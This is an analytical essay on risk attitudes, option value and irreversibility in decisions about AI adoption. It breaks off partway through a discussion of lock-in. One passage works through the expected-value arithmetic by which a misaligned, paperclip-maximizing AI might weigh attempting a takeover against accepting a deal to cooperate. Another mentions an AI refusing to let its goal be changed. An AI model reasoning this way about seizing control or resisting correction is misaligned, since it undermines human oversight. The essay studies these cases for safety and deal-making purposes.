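# Why an agent that values outcomes linearly may still choose cautious AI strategies

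## Linear value, concave value and the choice between a safe outcome and a gamble

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it does not know what its choice will lead to. In a common case, the agent chooses between a decent, nearly certain outcome and a gamble that may lead to something far better or to ruin. Several decisions about artificial intelligence (AI) have this form. A company may release a powerful system now or hold it back, a government may race a rival or sign a treaty, and an AI system with aims of its own may keep working for its developers or try to take control from them. The same arithmetic applies whether the agent is a person, a laboratory, a state or an AI system.

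How much risk an agent should accept depends on how its value rises with the amount of good it achieves. An agent that thinks two flourishing planets are exactly twice as good as one is not averse to risk as such, so it seems it should risk a decent future for a modest chance of the best one. Whether it actually should also depends on timing, errors in its estimates and what other agents do, all of which are separate from how it values outcomes.

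### Expected value, variance and the shapes of value

The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), an essay on making deals with AI systems whose goals differ from ours, gives the example of a choice between $40 for sure and a gamble with a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. The sure option has an expected value of $40, and the gamble has an expected value of 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $0 = $50.

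A person with linear value, for whom each dollar counts as much as the last, takes the gamble. Linear value rises in proportion to the amount of good achieved, so twice as much good is twice as valuable. Many people would take the $40 instead, which need not be a mistake. If the first $40 buys dinner and the next $60 buys things they could do without, then $100 is better than $40 but not two and a half times better. This is concave value, which rises with the amount of good but by less for each additional unit. Bounded value has a ceiling that no amount of good can exceed. A value that keeps rising towards a ceiling must eventually flatten out, but a concave value need not have a ceiling. For example, the square root of a quantity rises more and more slowly as the quantity grows, but it eventually exceeds any given number.

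Now raise the sure payment to $50. Both options have the same expected value and differ only in variance, the average squared distance of the outcomes from their mean, which is zero for the sure payment and 2,500 for the coin toss. The person with linear value is indifferent between them. For any smooth value function u, and a gamble with mean μ and variance σ² whose outcomes do not lie too far apart, expected value is approximately

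u(μ) + ½ u″(μ) σ²,

where u″ measures how the function bends. A concave function bends downwards, u″ is negative, and variance counts against the gamble. For a straight line u″ is zero and the variance term vanishes. In the linear case, moreover, this is no approximation: expected value depends on the mean alone, however far apart the outcomes lie.

A linear agent judges strategies only by their expected value, so the fact that a plan is risky does not in itself give the agent a reason to reject it. For the same reason, the agent sees no additional merit in a low-variance strategy, one whose possible outcomes are close together in value. An argument for caution can therefore persuade such an agent only by changing the expected values. It could show that success is less likely than the agent thought, that the prize is smaller, that failure is worse, or that the cautious option has benefits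 the agent left out.

### The break-even probability

Let the best outcome have size 1, failure size 0, and the safe outcome some size s in between. A bet pays 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. If u(0) = 0, the expected value of the bet is p × u(1), and the safe outcome is worth u(s). The agent bets if

p > u(s) / u(1).

The ratio on the right is the break-even probability, the chance of success at which the agent is indifferent between the bet and the safe alternative.

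Take s = 0.4, the proportion in the dollar example. An agent with linear value bets at anything above 40%. With square-root value the threshold is √0.4, or 63%. With the bounded function u(x) = 1 − exp(−5x) it is (1 − e⁻²) / (1 − e⁻⁵), or 87%. At the even odds of the coin toss only the linear agent bets. Other sizes of the safe outcome give other gaps:

| Safe outcome s | Linear value | Square-root value | 1 − exp(−5x) |
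|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 10% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 32% | 40% |
| 0.4 | 40% | 63% | 87% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 89% | 99% |

When the safe outcome is a hundredth of the prize, the square-root agent requires better odds than the agent with bounded value, because the square-root function rises steeply from zero. When the safe outcome is nearly as large as the prize, even the linear agent requires a high chance of success before it will gamble. The linear agent's reputation for recklessness comes from cases in which the safe outcome is tiny compared with the prize.

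Failure may also be worse than nothing. If it has value u(f), with f below zero, the break-even probability becomes (u(s) − u(f)) / (u(1) − u(f)). For a linear agent with s = 0.4 and a failure as bad as success is good (f = −1), that is 1.4 / 2, or 70% instead of 40%. This matters for what we can call a drastic bet, an irreversible choice that leads to either a very good or a very bad outcome. The linear agent becomes more careful here because the bad outcome lowers the expected value, not because the agent is averse to variance.

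### Linear in resources, not merely in utility

In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem about agents whose preferences satisfy four axioms. Such an agent can rank any two gambles; its rankings contain no cycles; no outcome is so good or so bad that any chance of it, however small, outweighs everything else; and mixing the same third outcome into two gambles does not change their order. Any such agent can be described as maximizing the expectation of some utility function. In that sense even the most timid of these agents is "linear in utility", because the theorem constructs utility from the agent's choices between gambles. The theorem does not determine how utility rises with dollars or galaxies.

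An example in *On expected utility, part 2*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, illustrates this. A gardener wants to go for a walk, but deer may eat her garden while she is away. Saving the garden is worth ten walks to her. If a walk with the garden intact has utility 1 and a walk that loses her the garden has utility 0, staying at home has utility 0.9, and she should go only if the chance of deer is below 10%. This is the break-even formula again, with a required chance of success of 90%. Yet the example contains no quantity in which her value could be linear or concave. The utility scale is also partly arbitrary, because she would make the same choices if all her utilities were multiplied by three and increased by seven.

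Linear value here means that utility rises in proportion to the good achieved and, at large scales, in proportion to the resources used to achieve it. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) connects this with separability, the idea that each region of space and time adds its own value to a future whatever the other regions contain. For example, a happy planet is worth no less because a billion others exist. The paper holds that only linear views are separable, so if value is separable, it is linear in resources at large enough scales.

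The case for linear value is easiest to see with lives. Suppose an agent can save either one person for certain or 1,000 people with a probability of 1%. The gamble saves ten people in expectation. *On expected utility, part 2* defends the gamble by rearranging it. The gamble is treated as a draw from an urn of 100 numbered balls, where all 1,000 people live if ball 1 comes out. Bob is one of them, and it makes no difference to him or anyone else whether his rescue depends on ball 1 or ball 2, since both are equally likely. We can therefore move Bob to ball 2, Sally to ball 3, and so on until each ball rescues ten people. The gamble now saves ten lives for certain, which is plainly better than saving one. If the 1,000 people are drowning together and the sure option would save one of them at random, each of them should want the gamble, because it gives them a 1% chance of living instead of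 0.1%.

This is a good argument, but it assumes that lives are units that can be moved around independently. An agent who cares about whether humanity survives at all, as well as how many people survive, will not accept every such move. The author also raises the standard worry that this kind of reasoning leads to fanaticism. If there is always some outcome good enough to be worth a coin toss against the present one, then chaining the tosses together implies that for any certain outcome, however good, and any probability, however small, some prize makes the long shot preferable. The author considers this a reason to be interested in bounded utility.

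### Why the difference is so large for AI

In ordinary life, the best possible outcome is seldom more than a few times larger than the safe one, so agents with linear and concave value functions often make the same choice. Advanced AI may make that ratio far larger. It could allow civilization to spread across much of the universe, but it could also end human history within a few years.

Moorhouse and MacAskill measure futures on a scale where extinction has value 0 and a best feasible future, one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, has value 1. A near-best future, or eutopia, has a value of at least 0.9. These values are break-even probabilities. As MacAskill (2025) explains in *Better Futures*, the series that contains the essay, a future has value p if a person is indifferent between getting it for certain and taking a gamble that yields a best feasible future with probability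 p and extinction otherwise.

On a linear view, even a very good future can have only a tiny fraction of the value of a best feasible future. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that a civilization starting from Earth could affect 20 billion galaxies. An ideal society spread over the whole Milky Way would therefore have one 20-billionth of the value of a best feasible future if the other galaxies were not put to very good use. They also argue that the best uses of a given stock of resources probably produce far more value than nearly all other uses, so even a happy civilization that filled the universe could miss most of the possible value.

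They then pose a choice between a gamble and a guarantee. The gamble gives a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise. The guarantee is what they call common-sense utopia, in which a hundred billion people at any time are wonderfully happy, free and at peace with each other, nature is restored, and animals and digital beings hardly suffer, but everyone stays within the solar system. Most people would find it monstrous to take the gamble, but on a linear view it is at least 180,000 times better. Its expected value is at least 0.00001 × 0.9, or nine millionths of the value of the best future, while the utopia is worth less than an ideal society across the Milky Way, which would itself have only one 20-billionth of that value.

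Moorhouse and MacAskill say that linear views can seem fanatical here, and they do not present the example as advice. According to a note in MacAskill's series, a linear view concerns how good outcomes and gambles are, and one could combine it with a rule against taking fanatical gambles. However, an agent who follows such a rule no longer maximizes expected value and does not need the arguments considered here. The intuition against the gamble is also one reason to treat value as bounded, although many bounded views behave almost linearly in practice.

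The disagreement arises even without tiny probabilities. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a safety-focused option with an upside-focused one. The safe option gives a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, 5% of eutopia and 5% of extinction. The upside-focused option gives 70% eutopia, 20% extinction and 10% dystopia. In their illustrative figures for a linear view, common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 and the worst feasible future −1. If we count eutopia as 1, extinction as 0 and dystopia as that worst future, the safe option scores about 0.05 and the upside-focused option 0.6. On a view with a ceiling and a floor on value, where common-sense utopia is worth 0.8 and the other values are unchanged, the safe option scores 0.77 and the upside-focused option still scores 0.6. The order reverses solely because the second view places a higher value on common-sense utopia, a very good but small future.

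Economists have found the same sensitivity when the outcome is consumption rather than galaxies. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asked when society should continue rapid progress in AI that might cause extinction. Jones found that with logarithmic utility, the gains in consumption can justify a 1-in-3 chance of extinction. If the coefficient of relative risk aversion, a standard measure of how sharply utility flattens, is 2 or more, the models become very conservative about extinction risk.

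In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) calculated the highest extinction risk a benevolent planner would accept in exchange for transformative AI, meaning AI able to do all economically valuable work. The planner chooses between an economy that grows at 1.75% a year without such AI and one that grows much faster with it but carries some chance of immediate extinction. Utility from consumption C is (C^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ), where θ is the coefficient of relative risk aversion. Utility is linear at θ = 0 and logarithmic in the limit as θ approaches 1. When θ is above 1, utility has a ceiling of 1 / (θ − 1). With growth of 30% under AI and a yearly discount rate of 3%, the planner accepts an extinction risk of up to 45% at θ = 1, 0.28% at θ = 1.5 (the paper's text prints 0.0028%, but its table gives the fraction 0.0028), and about 0.001% at θ = 2.

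An agent with logarithmic value, which is concave, will still accept a gamble with odds not much better than a coin toss. Concavity alone therefore does not make an agent cautious about AI; in these models, caution appears only when value has an upper bound. At θ = 0.7, the planner accepts any risk short of certain extinction, because consumption grows fast enough relative to the discount rate that the sum of future utility is infinite. The same is true at θ = 0, which lies outside the range that Growiec and Prettner tabulate, so a linear planner in their model would also accept any risk short of certain extinction. This result deserves limited weight because it depends on consumption growing at 30% a year forever, which is impossible with a finite number of galaxies. But a finite prize can still be large enough to give the linear planner a very low break-even probability.

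Growiec and Prettner doubt that near-linear agents exist only in theory. They expect a few political leaders or heads of frontier AI laboratories to decide whether to take the gamble. In their view, these people's public conduct suggests exceptionally little aversion to existential risk, and competition may make them feel forced to gamble. Growiec and Prettner offer no measurement to support this judgement of character, but it is a reason to ask what could restrain an agent who would not be persuaded by an appeal to risk aversion.

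The agent may also be the AI system itself. Forethought's essay describes a system that wants as many paperclips as possible, and so values resources linearly, and that believes it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe. Humans would have to offer it more than half of the universe's resources to make cooperation more attractive than attempting a takeover. This uses the break-even formula in reverse, to find how large s must be for a given p. If the system's value is strongly concave in resources, the necessary s can be tiny. The essay uses the utility function u(w) = 1 − exp(−αw), where w is wealth in dollars. With α = 0.01, and a system that thinks humans have a 51% chance of keeping their promise, an offer of about $394 is enough to make cooperation more attractive than a 50% chance of everything.

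With α = 0.000001, the required payment is about $3.94 million, and the system's attitude to risk depends on the stakes. It is approximately indifferent between $1,000 for certain and an even chance of $2,001, as a linear agent nearly would be. But it would give up an even chance of the universe for a sum that a large company could pay. How an agent bets with small amounts may therefore be a poor guide to how it would bet with large ones. Attitudes to risk can also differ between systems with the same final goal. Two systems may both want only paperclips and differ only in how much each further unit of resources is worth to them.

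### Permanent settlement and temporary caution

"Playing safe" can mean either permanent settlement or temporary caution, and much of the apparent conflict between linear value and caution comes from confusing the two. Permanent settlement means accepting a decent outcome for good and giving up the chance of a much better one. For example, the major powers might ban all AI beyond the human level and hand enforcement to automated systems that no later government can switch off. People would live well in the solar system, but nothing greater would ever be possible. Temporary caution means avoiding a drastic bet for now while keeping the best outcomes reachable. A laboratory that delays releasing a powerful system for a year, while researchers test whether its goals are what they seem, is cautious in this sense because it can still release the system afterwards.

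Linear agents look most reckless in examples where choosing the safe option means giving up the larger gain for good. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's choice, common-sense utopia stays within the solar system forever. Growiec and Prettner's planner compares building transformative AI at once with never having it, and cannot wait twenty years to build it, when the risk might be smaller. The safe option in such a comparison is worth only s. If s is one 20-billionth, a linear agent should refuse the safe option unless the gamble's chance of success is extremely small, because the agent is not averse to variance.

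In MacAskill's series, the closest thing to a goal for temporary caution is viatopia, his term for a state of the world from which society can guide itself towards near-best outcomes, whatever those turn out to be. He suggests that in such a state existential risk would be very low, many possible futures would still be open, and people would make major decisions by careful reflection. The series lists explicitly temporary commitments and slowing the intelligence explosion, the rapid self-improvement of AI, among the ways of keeping options open. An agent can pursue all of this without settling for a small future.

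For a linear agent, the cautious option is then no longer worth only s, the small value of the settlement, because the agent could still win the prize later, with some other probability. The cautious option may even be worth more than betting at once. The agent is choosing between a bet now and a possible bet later, and the better choice depends on what it can learn in the meantime and what it could lose by waiting.

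## The value of learning before an irreversible choice

An agent that will know more next year can choose better then, provided the choice is still open. This gives an agent with linear value a reason to put off a bet, even though it has no dislike of risk.

Suppose the agent must pick an action a whose value, B(a, θ), depends on a fact θ that it does not yet know. If it learns θ first, it can pick whichever action suits the fact as it turns out. For any given θ, that action is worth at least as much as any action the agent might have fixed on beforehand. The same must then be true on average over all the values θ could take, even when we compare with the action that looked best in advance. In symbols, with both maxima taken over the available actions,

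E[max B(a, θ)] ≥ max E[B(a, θ)].

The left side of the inequality is the expected value of choosing after learning, and the right side is the expected value of choosing before. The difference is the information value. It cannot be negative, because the agent is free to ignore what it learns, and it is zero if the agent would do the same thing whatever it learned. The inequality holds however value rises with the good achieved, so B can be linear in dollars, lives or galaxies. If the agent receives only a noisy signal about θ, the inequality still holds, with B replaced by its expected value given the signal.

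An agent benefits from learning only if it can still act on what it learns, and an irreversible action prevents that. Option value is the gain from keeping a choice open so that the agent can make it later with better information. An agent that compares its options only by their expected values on today's information ignores this gain, so it commits too readily.

### A bold plan and a modest plan

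Suppose a bold plan is worth 1 if a certain theory is right and 0 if it is wrong. The theory has a 50% chance of being right, and the agent cannot undo the plan once it has started. The alternative is a modest plan worth 0.4 in either case. The agent may also wait one period before choosing, but waiting reduces all payoffs by 5%.

| What the agent does | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
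| Acts now | 0.5 × 1 | 0.5 |
| Waits for certain knowledge | 0.95 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4) | 0.665 |
| Waits for a signal that is right 80% of the time | 0.95 × (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) | 0.57 |
| Waits for a signal that is right 60% of the time | 0.95 × (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) | 0.475 |

If the agent acts now, it chooses the bold plan, whose expected value is 0.5, over the cautious plan, which is worth 0.4. If it waits until it knows whether the bold plan will work, it still chooses that plan half the time. In the other half, it chooses the cautious plan and gets 0.4 instead of nothing, which accounts for the entire gain from waiting.

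If the signal is right 80% of the time, good news raises the chance that the theory is right to 80%, and bad news lowers it to 20%. After bad news the bold plan is worth only 0.2, so the agent switches to the modest plan. If the signal is right only 60% of the time, the bold plan is still worth 0.4 after bad news, the same as the modest plan. Switching then gains nothing, and the agent loses 5% of the expected value by waiting. Waiting breaks even when the signal's accuracy q satisfies 0.95 × (0.5q + 0.2) = 0.5, which gives a q of about 65%.

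Waiting can also be better than settling for the modest plan. If the chance that the theory is right falls to 30%, an agent that had to choose today would take the modest plan, worth 0.4. Waiting for certain knowledge is worth 0.95 × (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.4), or about 0.55. If the modest plan is permanent, option value counts against it for the same reason it counts against the bold plan.

However, the size of the gain depends on what the agent can do after bad news. When the bold plan looks better in advance, learning for certain whether the theory is right is worth (1 − p)s before subtracting the loss from delay, where p is the chance that the theory is right and s is the value of the modest plan. With p = 0.5 and s = 0.4, this is 0.2. But on a linear view, Moorhouse and MacAskill's common-sense utopia is worth almost nothing next to the best future. If that is the agent's only fallback, learning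 is worth almost nothing too, and the agent should not give up 5% of the prize for it.

Waiting is far more attractive if an agent that learns its first plan would fail can try another with the same payoff. Suppose a second bold plan, also worth 1, succeeds exactly when the first fails. Choosing either plan now has an expected value of 0.5, while waiting for certain knowledge is worth 0.95, even if the modest plan is worthless. Waiting also becomes more attractive if failure is worse than nothing. If failure is worth −1 and the modest plan is worthless, betting now has an expected value of zero, while waiting for certain knowledge is worth 0.475. The argument for waiting is therefore strong for a linear agent when a mistake would be very bad or when the agent could use what it learns to make a better attempt, but weak when it could only use the knowledge to switch to a plan of little value.

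### Arrow, Fisher and Henry

Economists worked out this effect for decisions about land and showed that it does not require risk aversion (Arrow and Fisher 1974, *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*; Henry 1974, *Investment decisions under uncertainty*). Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He proved that a planner who replaces each uncertain quantity with its expected value will take the irreversible decision more often than is optimal, even if the planner is risk-neutral.

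The simplest version of the model is in a later paper by one of the originators, Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*. In each of two periods, someone decides whether to preserve or develop a tract of land. Development in the first period rules out preservation in the second. At the start of the second period the decision-maker learns θ, which determines the benefits of each course from then on. Write 0 for preservation, 1 for development, and B₁ and B₂ for the benefits in the two periods. The expected values are

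- preserve now: B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}]
- develop now: B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)]

Someone who overlooks the learning will value preservation at B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}. By the inequality above, this value is never higher than the correct one, and the shortfall is the option value. The value of developing now is the same in both calculations, so the error always favours development. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, have made this error.

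The term "option value" has caused some confusion because an older literature used it for something that does depend on risk aversion and can be negative. Arrow and Fisher therefore originally called their concept "quasi-option value". The OECD names three conditions for it: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. Fisher makes the last two depend on each other, since the ability to postpone a project and the information gained by waiting are each valuable only because of the other.

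In the example, an agent that waits and learns nothing gets 0.95 × 0.5, or 0.475. If it instead gains certain knowledge by waiting, it gets 0.665, so the option value is 0.19. The delay loses 5% of the 0.5 that the agent could have had at once, or 0.025, which leaves a net gain of 0.165. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) gives the corresponding rule for a firm, which should commit only when deferring the project costs more than the expected value of the information it would gain.

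The result is clearest when the choice is all-or-nothing or benefits rise linearly. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some conclusions change when the land can be developed to any degree. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, from the research institute Resources for the Future, reports that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognized but fails when the elasticity of intertemporal substitution is low, meaning that the agent strongly dislikes having much in one period and little in another. An agent with linear value does not mind this, so the exception does not apply to it.

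Option value can also favour early action when waiting is the irreversible course. If someone delays controlling pollution to gather more evidence, the ecosystem may collapse irreversibly in the meantime.

### When option value favours variance

Now suppose the bold plan is reversible. The agent can try it for one period, see whether the theory is right, and switch to the modest plan if the theory is wrong. The modest plan would then start one period late and be worth 0.38, so trying the bold plan at once is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.38, or 0.69. This beats waiting for certain knowledge, which was worth 0.665, because the agent does not have to delay a plan that works.

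A riskier plan would be even better. Suppose the bold plan were replaced by one that has a 25% chance of being worth 2 and is otherwise worth nothing. Its expected value is also 0.5, so a linear agent that could not undo either plan would be indifferent between them. If the agent can abandon them, the riskier plan is worth 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 0.38, or 0.785. The agent still values outcomes linearly, but the option to abandon a plan limits its losses without reducing its gains, so the option is worth more when the outcomes are more widely spread.

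Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, developed this into a general theory of search. A searcher named Pandora faces several closed boxes, each containing an unknown reward. Opening a box costs money and may take time. She opens them one at a time, stops whenever she likes and keeps only the best reward she has found. She maximizes expected discounted value, so she is not averse to risk.

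Weitzman's opening example is a research department looking for a cheaper way to make a product. The alpha process costs 15 to develop, takes one period, and will save either 100 or 55, with equal probability. The omega process costs 20, takes two periods, and has a 20% chance of saving 240 but otherwise saves nothing. At an interest rate of 10% per period, developing alpha alone is worth 55.5 and developing omega alone is worth 19.7. The department should still start with omega, which is worth 56.3, against 55.9 for starting with alpha, even though alpha is cheaper and quicker to develop and its savings have a higher mean, a higher minimum and less variation. Starting with omega lets the department avoid the cost of alpha if omega succeeds and still develop alpha if omega fails.

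The general rule assigns each box a reservation price, the sure reward at which Pandora would be indifferent between taking that reward and opening the box. She should always open the box with the highest reservation price and stop when her best reward so far exceeds the reservation price of every closed box. If a box costs c to open and contains R with probability p and nothing otherwise, then without discounting its reservation price is

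z = R − c/p.

Suppose two boxes each cost 10 to open. One has a 50% chance of containing 40, and the other has a 10% chance of containing 200. Both have an expected net gain of 10, but their reservation prices are 20 and 100, so Pandora should open the riskier box first. Changing how rewards are distributed below a box's reservation price does not change that price, because she does not have to keep those rewards.

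Caution returns once opening a box can do lasting damage. In a footnote, Weitzman suggests that the discount factor could stand for the chance that no catastrophic accident ends the search and wipes out every reward. Let k be the chance that opening the long shot causes such an accident. Its reservation price is then

z = ((1 − k)pR − c) / (1 − (1 − k)(1 − p)).

At k = 5%, this falls from 100 to about 62. Once k exceeds about 21%, it drops below 20, and Pandora should open the safer box first.

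Because of option value, a linear agent should be bolder than its expected values alone would suggest when it can discard a bad result, and more careful when the choice is irreversible. Weitzman warns that the exact rule does not readily generalize. It assumes that opening one box reveals nothing about the others and that the best reward found so far always remains available.

### Learning about AI by waiting

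*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies these ideas to how quickly society should adopt AI. It models an economy of many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The planner is risk-neutral, so value is linear in output minus damage. The new technology may cause a disaster, after which every sector still using it suffers damage in proportion to the technology's capability. Each sector using it when the disaster strikes has a fixed chance of being unable to switch back.

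The planner learns by waiting. If a disaster is coming, it has a constant chance of arriving each year, whether or not anyone has adopted the technology. Each year without a disaster therefore makes it less likely that one is coming. Until a disaster arrives, the probability μ that one is coming falls at the rate λμ(1 − μ), where λ is the yearly arrival rate of a disaster that is coming.

When damage is at least as large as the new technology's output, and both technologies suit the sector equally well, the planner should switch a sector if

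Q_N − Q_O > μλη [Q_O / (ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1) Q_N / (ρ − g_N)].

Here Q_N and Q_O are the output of the new and old technologies in the sector, g_N and g_O are their growth rates, and ρ is the discount rate. η is the chance of being unable to switch back, and δ is damage as a multiple of the new technology's output. The left side is the extra output from switching now. The right side is the chance that a disaster happens and the sector cannot switch back, multiplied by what the sector would then lose over all future years.

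Acemoglu and Lensman find that adoption should be gradual, and that it should usually start slowly and accelerate only once the planner is fairly sure that no disaster is coming. In their numerical example, the initial probability of disaster is 20%, and if a disaster is coming, the expected wait is 20 years. Half of the sectors using the new technology cannot switch back, and damage ranges from one to five times output. The old technology grows at 2% a year and the discount rate is 4%. If the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, full adoption takes about 40 years, by which time the probability of disaster has fallen to about 3%.

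If the new technology grows at 3.8%, full adoption takes almost 60 years. A better technology should spread more slowly because its damage grows with its capability. In the formula, a permanent loss is worth 1 / (ρ − g_N) times the loss in its first year, so raising the growth rate g_N from 2.6% to 3.8% increases this multiple from about 71 to 500. Growth also makes a short delay matter less, since most of the benefits lie far in the future. The exact figures are sensitive to how close the growth rate is to the discount rate, and the effect of faster growth reverses in sectors where damage is smaller than the technology's output.

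In Growiec and Prettner's model, by contrast, faster growth makes the planner accept more risk, because refusal is final and the planner gives up more by refusing when growth is faster. Acemoglu and Lensman's planner can still adopt the technology later, so faster growth mainly increases the loss from getting stuck with it.

The case for delay also assumes that the new technology keeps improving even if no sector uses it, and that the planner would still learn of a disaster in that case. Acemoglu and Lensman make the second assumption for simplicity. They defend it by arguing that people can gradually recognize many potential misuses without widespread adoption, but they also say that early adoption might help society learn.

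### Learning about AI by deploying it

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) models a case where harm can be discovered only through adoption. A planner chooses how widely to adopt AI in each of two periods, on a scale from 0 to 1. Full adoption brings a benefit b per period and, if AI is harmful, damage d, which is larger than b. Benefit and damage are both proportional to adoption. The planner initially believes AI is harmful with probability μ.

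If AI is harmful and the planner adopts it to level x in the first period, the planner receives a warning with probability x. Full adoption therefore reveals the truth for certain, while no adoption reveals nothing. If the planner adopts partially and sees no warning, the probability of harm falls to

μ(1 − x) / (μ(1 − x) + 1 − μ).

Suppose first that the planner can reverse adoption. Full adoption yields b − μd in the first period. In the second the planner keeps AI only if it has proved harmless, which adds δ(1 − μ)b, where δ is now the discount factor between periods. The total is positive if

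μ < (1 + δ)b / (d + δb).

(The denominator has a minus sign in the January 2024 version, but the payoffs Gans uses to derive the threshold give a plus.) With b = 0.4, d = 1 and δ = 0.9, a planner who could learn nothing would adopt AI only if the probability of harm was below 40%, while one who learns by adopting would accept a probability of up to 56%. At 50%, the planner who learns expects to lose 0.1 in the first period and gain 0.18 in the second.

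If adoption is irreversible, a planner who discovers harm cannot reduce adoption below its current level. With the same numbers and a 30% probability of harm, a planner with nothing to learn would adopt fully. If adoption reveals harm, the best level in the first period is about 81%, because holding some adoption back limits the loss if harm is discovered. At a probability of 42%, a planner with nothing to learn would not adopt at all. But if adoption is the only way to learn, the best level is about 46%, since the planner may find that expansion is worthwhile. Above roughly 44%, even partial adoption is not worthwhile, so the planner does not adopt.

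Gans compares these cases with what he calls lab learning, in which harm is discovered at a fixed rate regardless of adoption, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's model. The table shows how learning changes first-period adoption relative to that of a planner who cannot learn. An optimist is a planner who would adopt AI on present evidence, and a pessimist is one who would not.

| How the planner learns | Reversible adoption | Irreversible adoption |
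|---|---|---|
| By deploying AI | Faster | Slower for an optimist, faster for a pessimist if not too pessimistic |
| In the laboratory, as time passes | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

If an agent can learn only by deploying AI, a pause teaches it nothing, which can favour faster adoption. In the bold plan example, waiting would give the agent a signal no better than a coin toss. Its expected value would fall by 5% to 0.475, and it would face the same choice knowing no more than before. Deployment would give it information it could use, provided it could withdraw some of what it had deployed.

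The right assumption depends on the harm. Gans argues that laboratory tests work well when the process under study behaves the same way in the world, as with drugs or building materials. They work less well when people change their behaviour in response to the technology. For example, generative AI may demotivate students by making assessment harder, but it may also give them new ways to learn. A laboratory test would probably not show the net effect.

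Gans is mainly concerned with lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, and he treats catastrophic risk as largely a separate matter. His model always has a second period in which the planner can use what it has learned. But deployment may reveal a catastrophic harm only by causing it, so the model gives little support for taking a drastic bet in order to learn from it. Gans's column *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024) instead recommends small-scale experiments to find harms while people can still limit the damage.

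In practice, society learns about AI both by using it and by waiting. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models both kinds of learning. In the model, a firm decides in each period how far to scale up a technology and can never scale it back down. Information about the technology's dangers arrives as the scale grows and as time passes. Some dangers may appear only after the technology has been in wide use for long enough, so a small trial or a long pause might not reveal them.

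In the model, the firm's payoff is a convex function of society's, so the firm gains more than society from success or suffers less from failure. This would be true of a firm with linear value in a society with concave value. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that a regulator who does not know what the firm will learn, or exactly what it wants, gets the best worst-case result from an adaptive speed limit. The limit caps the scale of the technology in each period, and the regulator adjusts it as evidence comes in.

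The firm is free to go more slowly than the cap allows. It may choose to do so even though it is more inclined to gamble than society is, because holding back now lets it stop later if the news is bad. The proof relies on this, showing that whenever the firm chooses to go slower than the cap, society does at least as well as if the regulator had set the pace directly. Koh and Sanguanmoo add that time may allow people to make a dangerous technology safe. In that case, waiting improves the odds of a good outcome as well as the agent's knowledge of those odds.

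## Which AI choices close off the future, and who would use an open option

Most models of waiting assume a single planner who stays in charge and uses what it learned in the first period to decide in the second. Decisions about AI seldom work like that, because the people who decide in twenty years may not be the people who chose to wait, and they may have no interest in the evidence. Waiting therefore raises expected value only if the choice is hard to reverse, somebody learns something relevant in the meantime, and whoever decides later is able and willing to use that knowledge. If the choice were easy to reverse, the agent could act now and correct itself later.

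### Whose consent a reversal would need

AI decisions differ in who would have to agree to undo them. If a company keeps a model on its own computers, where users can send it requests but never get a copy, the company can restrict or withdraw the model without anyone else's agreement. It cannot undo what users have already done with the model, and withdrawal gets harder as other firms start to depend on it, but the company can still reverse most of its decision.

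If the company instead publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves, anyone can copy them, and undoing that would require everyone with a copy to delete it. A company that keeps its weights private this year can still publish them next year, so option value favours holding back when there is doubt. This reason for holding back is stronger for a dangerous model than for a weak one, because the company will have little to regret if it publishes a weak model, even though that decision is equally irreversible.

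A government that hands its army or administration to AI systems can take them back only if whoever then controls those systems cooperates, even if the handover is legally as easy to repeal as any other law. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), which argues that people concerned with the long term should do more than prevent catastrophes, treats a handover of control from humanity to AI as a key moment of lock-in, whether or not humanity chooses it. The hardest decision to reverse would be giving an AI system a permanent goal and the power to protect it, because the system's task would then include refusing any request to change that goal.

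In Fisher's land example, development is irreversible because nobody can restore the land. The political cases are different, since a ruler may be able to change course but never do so. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) therefore defines a feature of the world as locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain beforehand and much less uncertain afterwards, whether or not anyone could still change it. The paper acknowledges as a drawback that this definition does not distinguish a rash decision from the settled view of a society that has thought for a long time and remains open to persuasion. But the definition suits an expected-value calculation, because an option that nobody will ever use adds no expected value.

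### How AI could make arrangements last

History gives reason to doubt that any political arrangement is permanent. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", for example, lasted twelve years. Finnveden and colleagues think such cases are a poor guide to the future because AI could weaken four causes of past political change: foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, new technology and internal rebellion. It is unclear how much the ageing and death of leaders mattered even in the past. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which Finnveden and colleagues also cite, indicates that the average dictator would have held power only four years longer without ageing.

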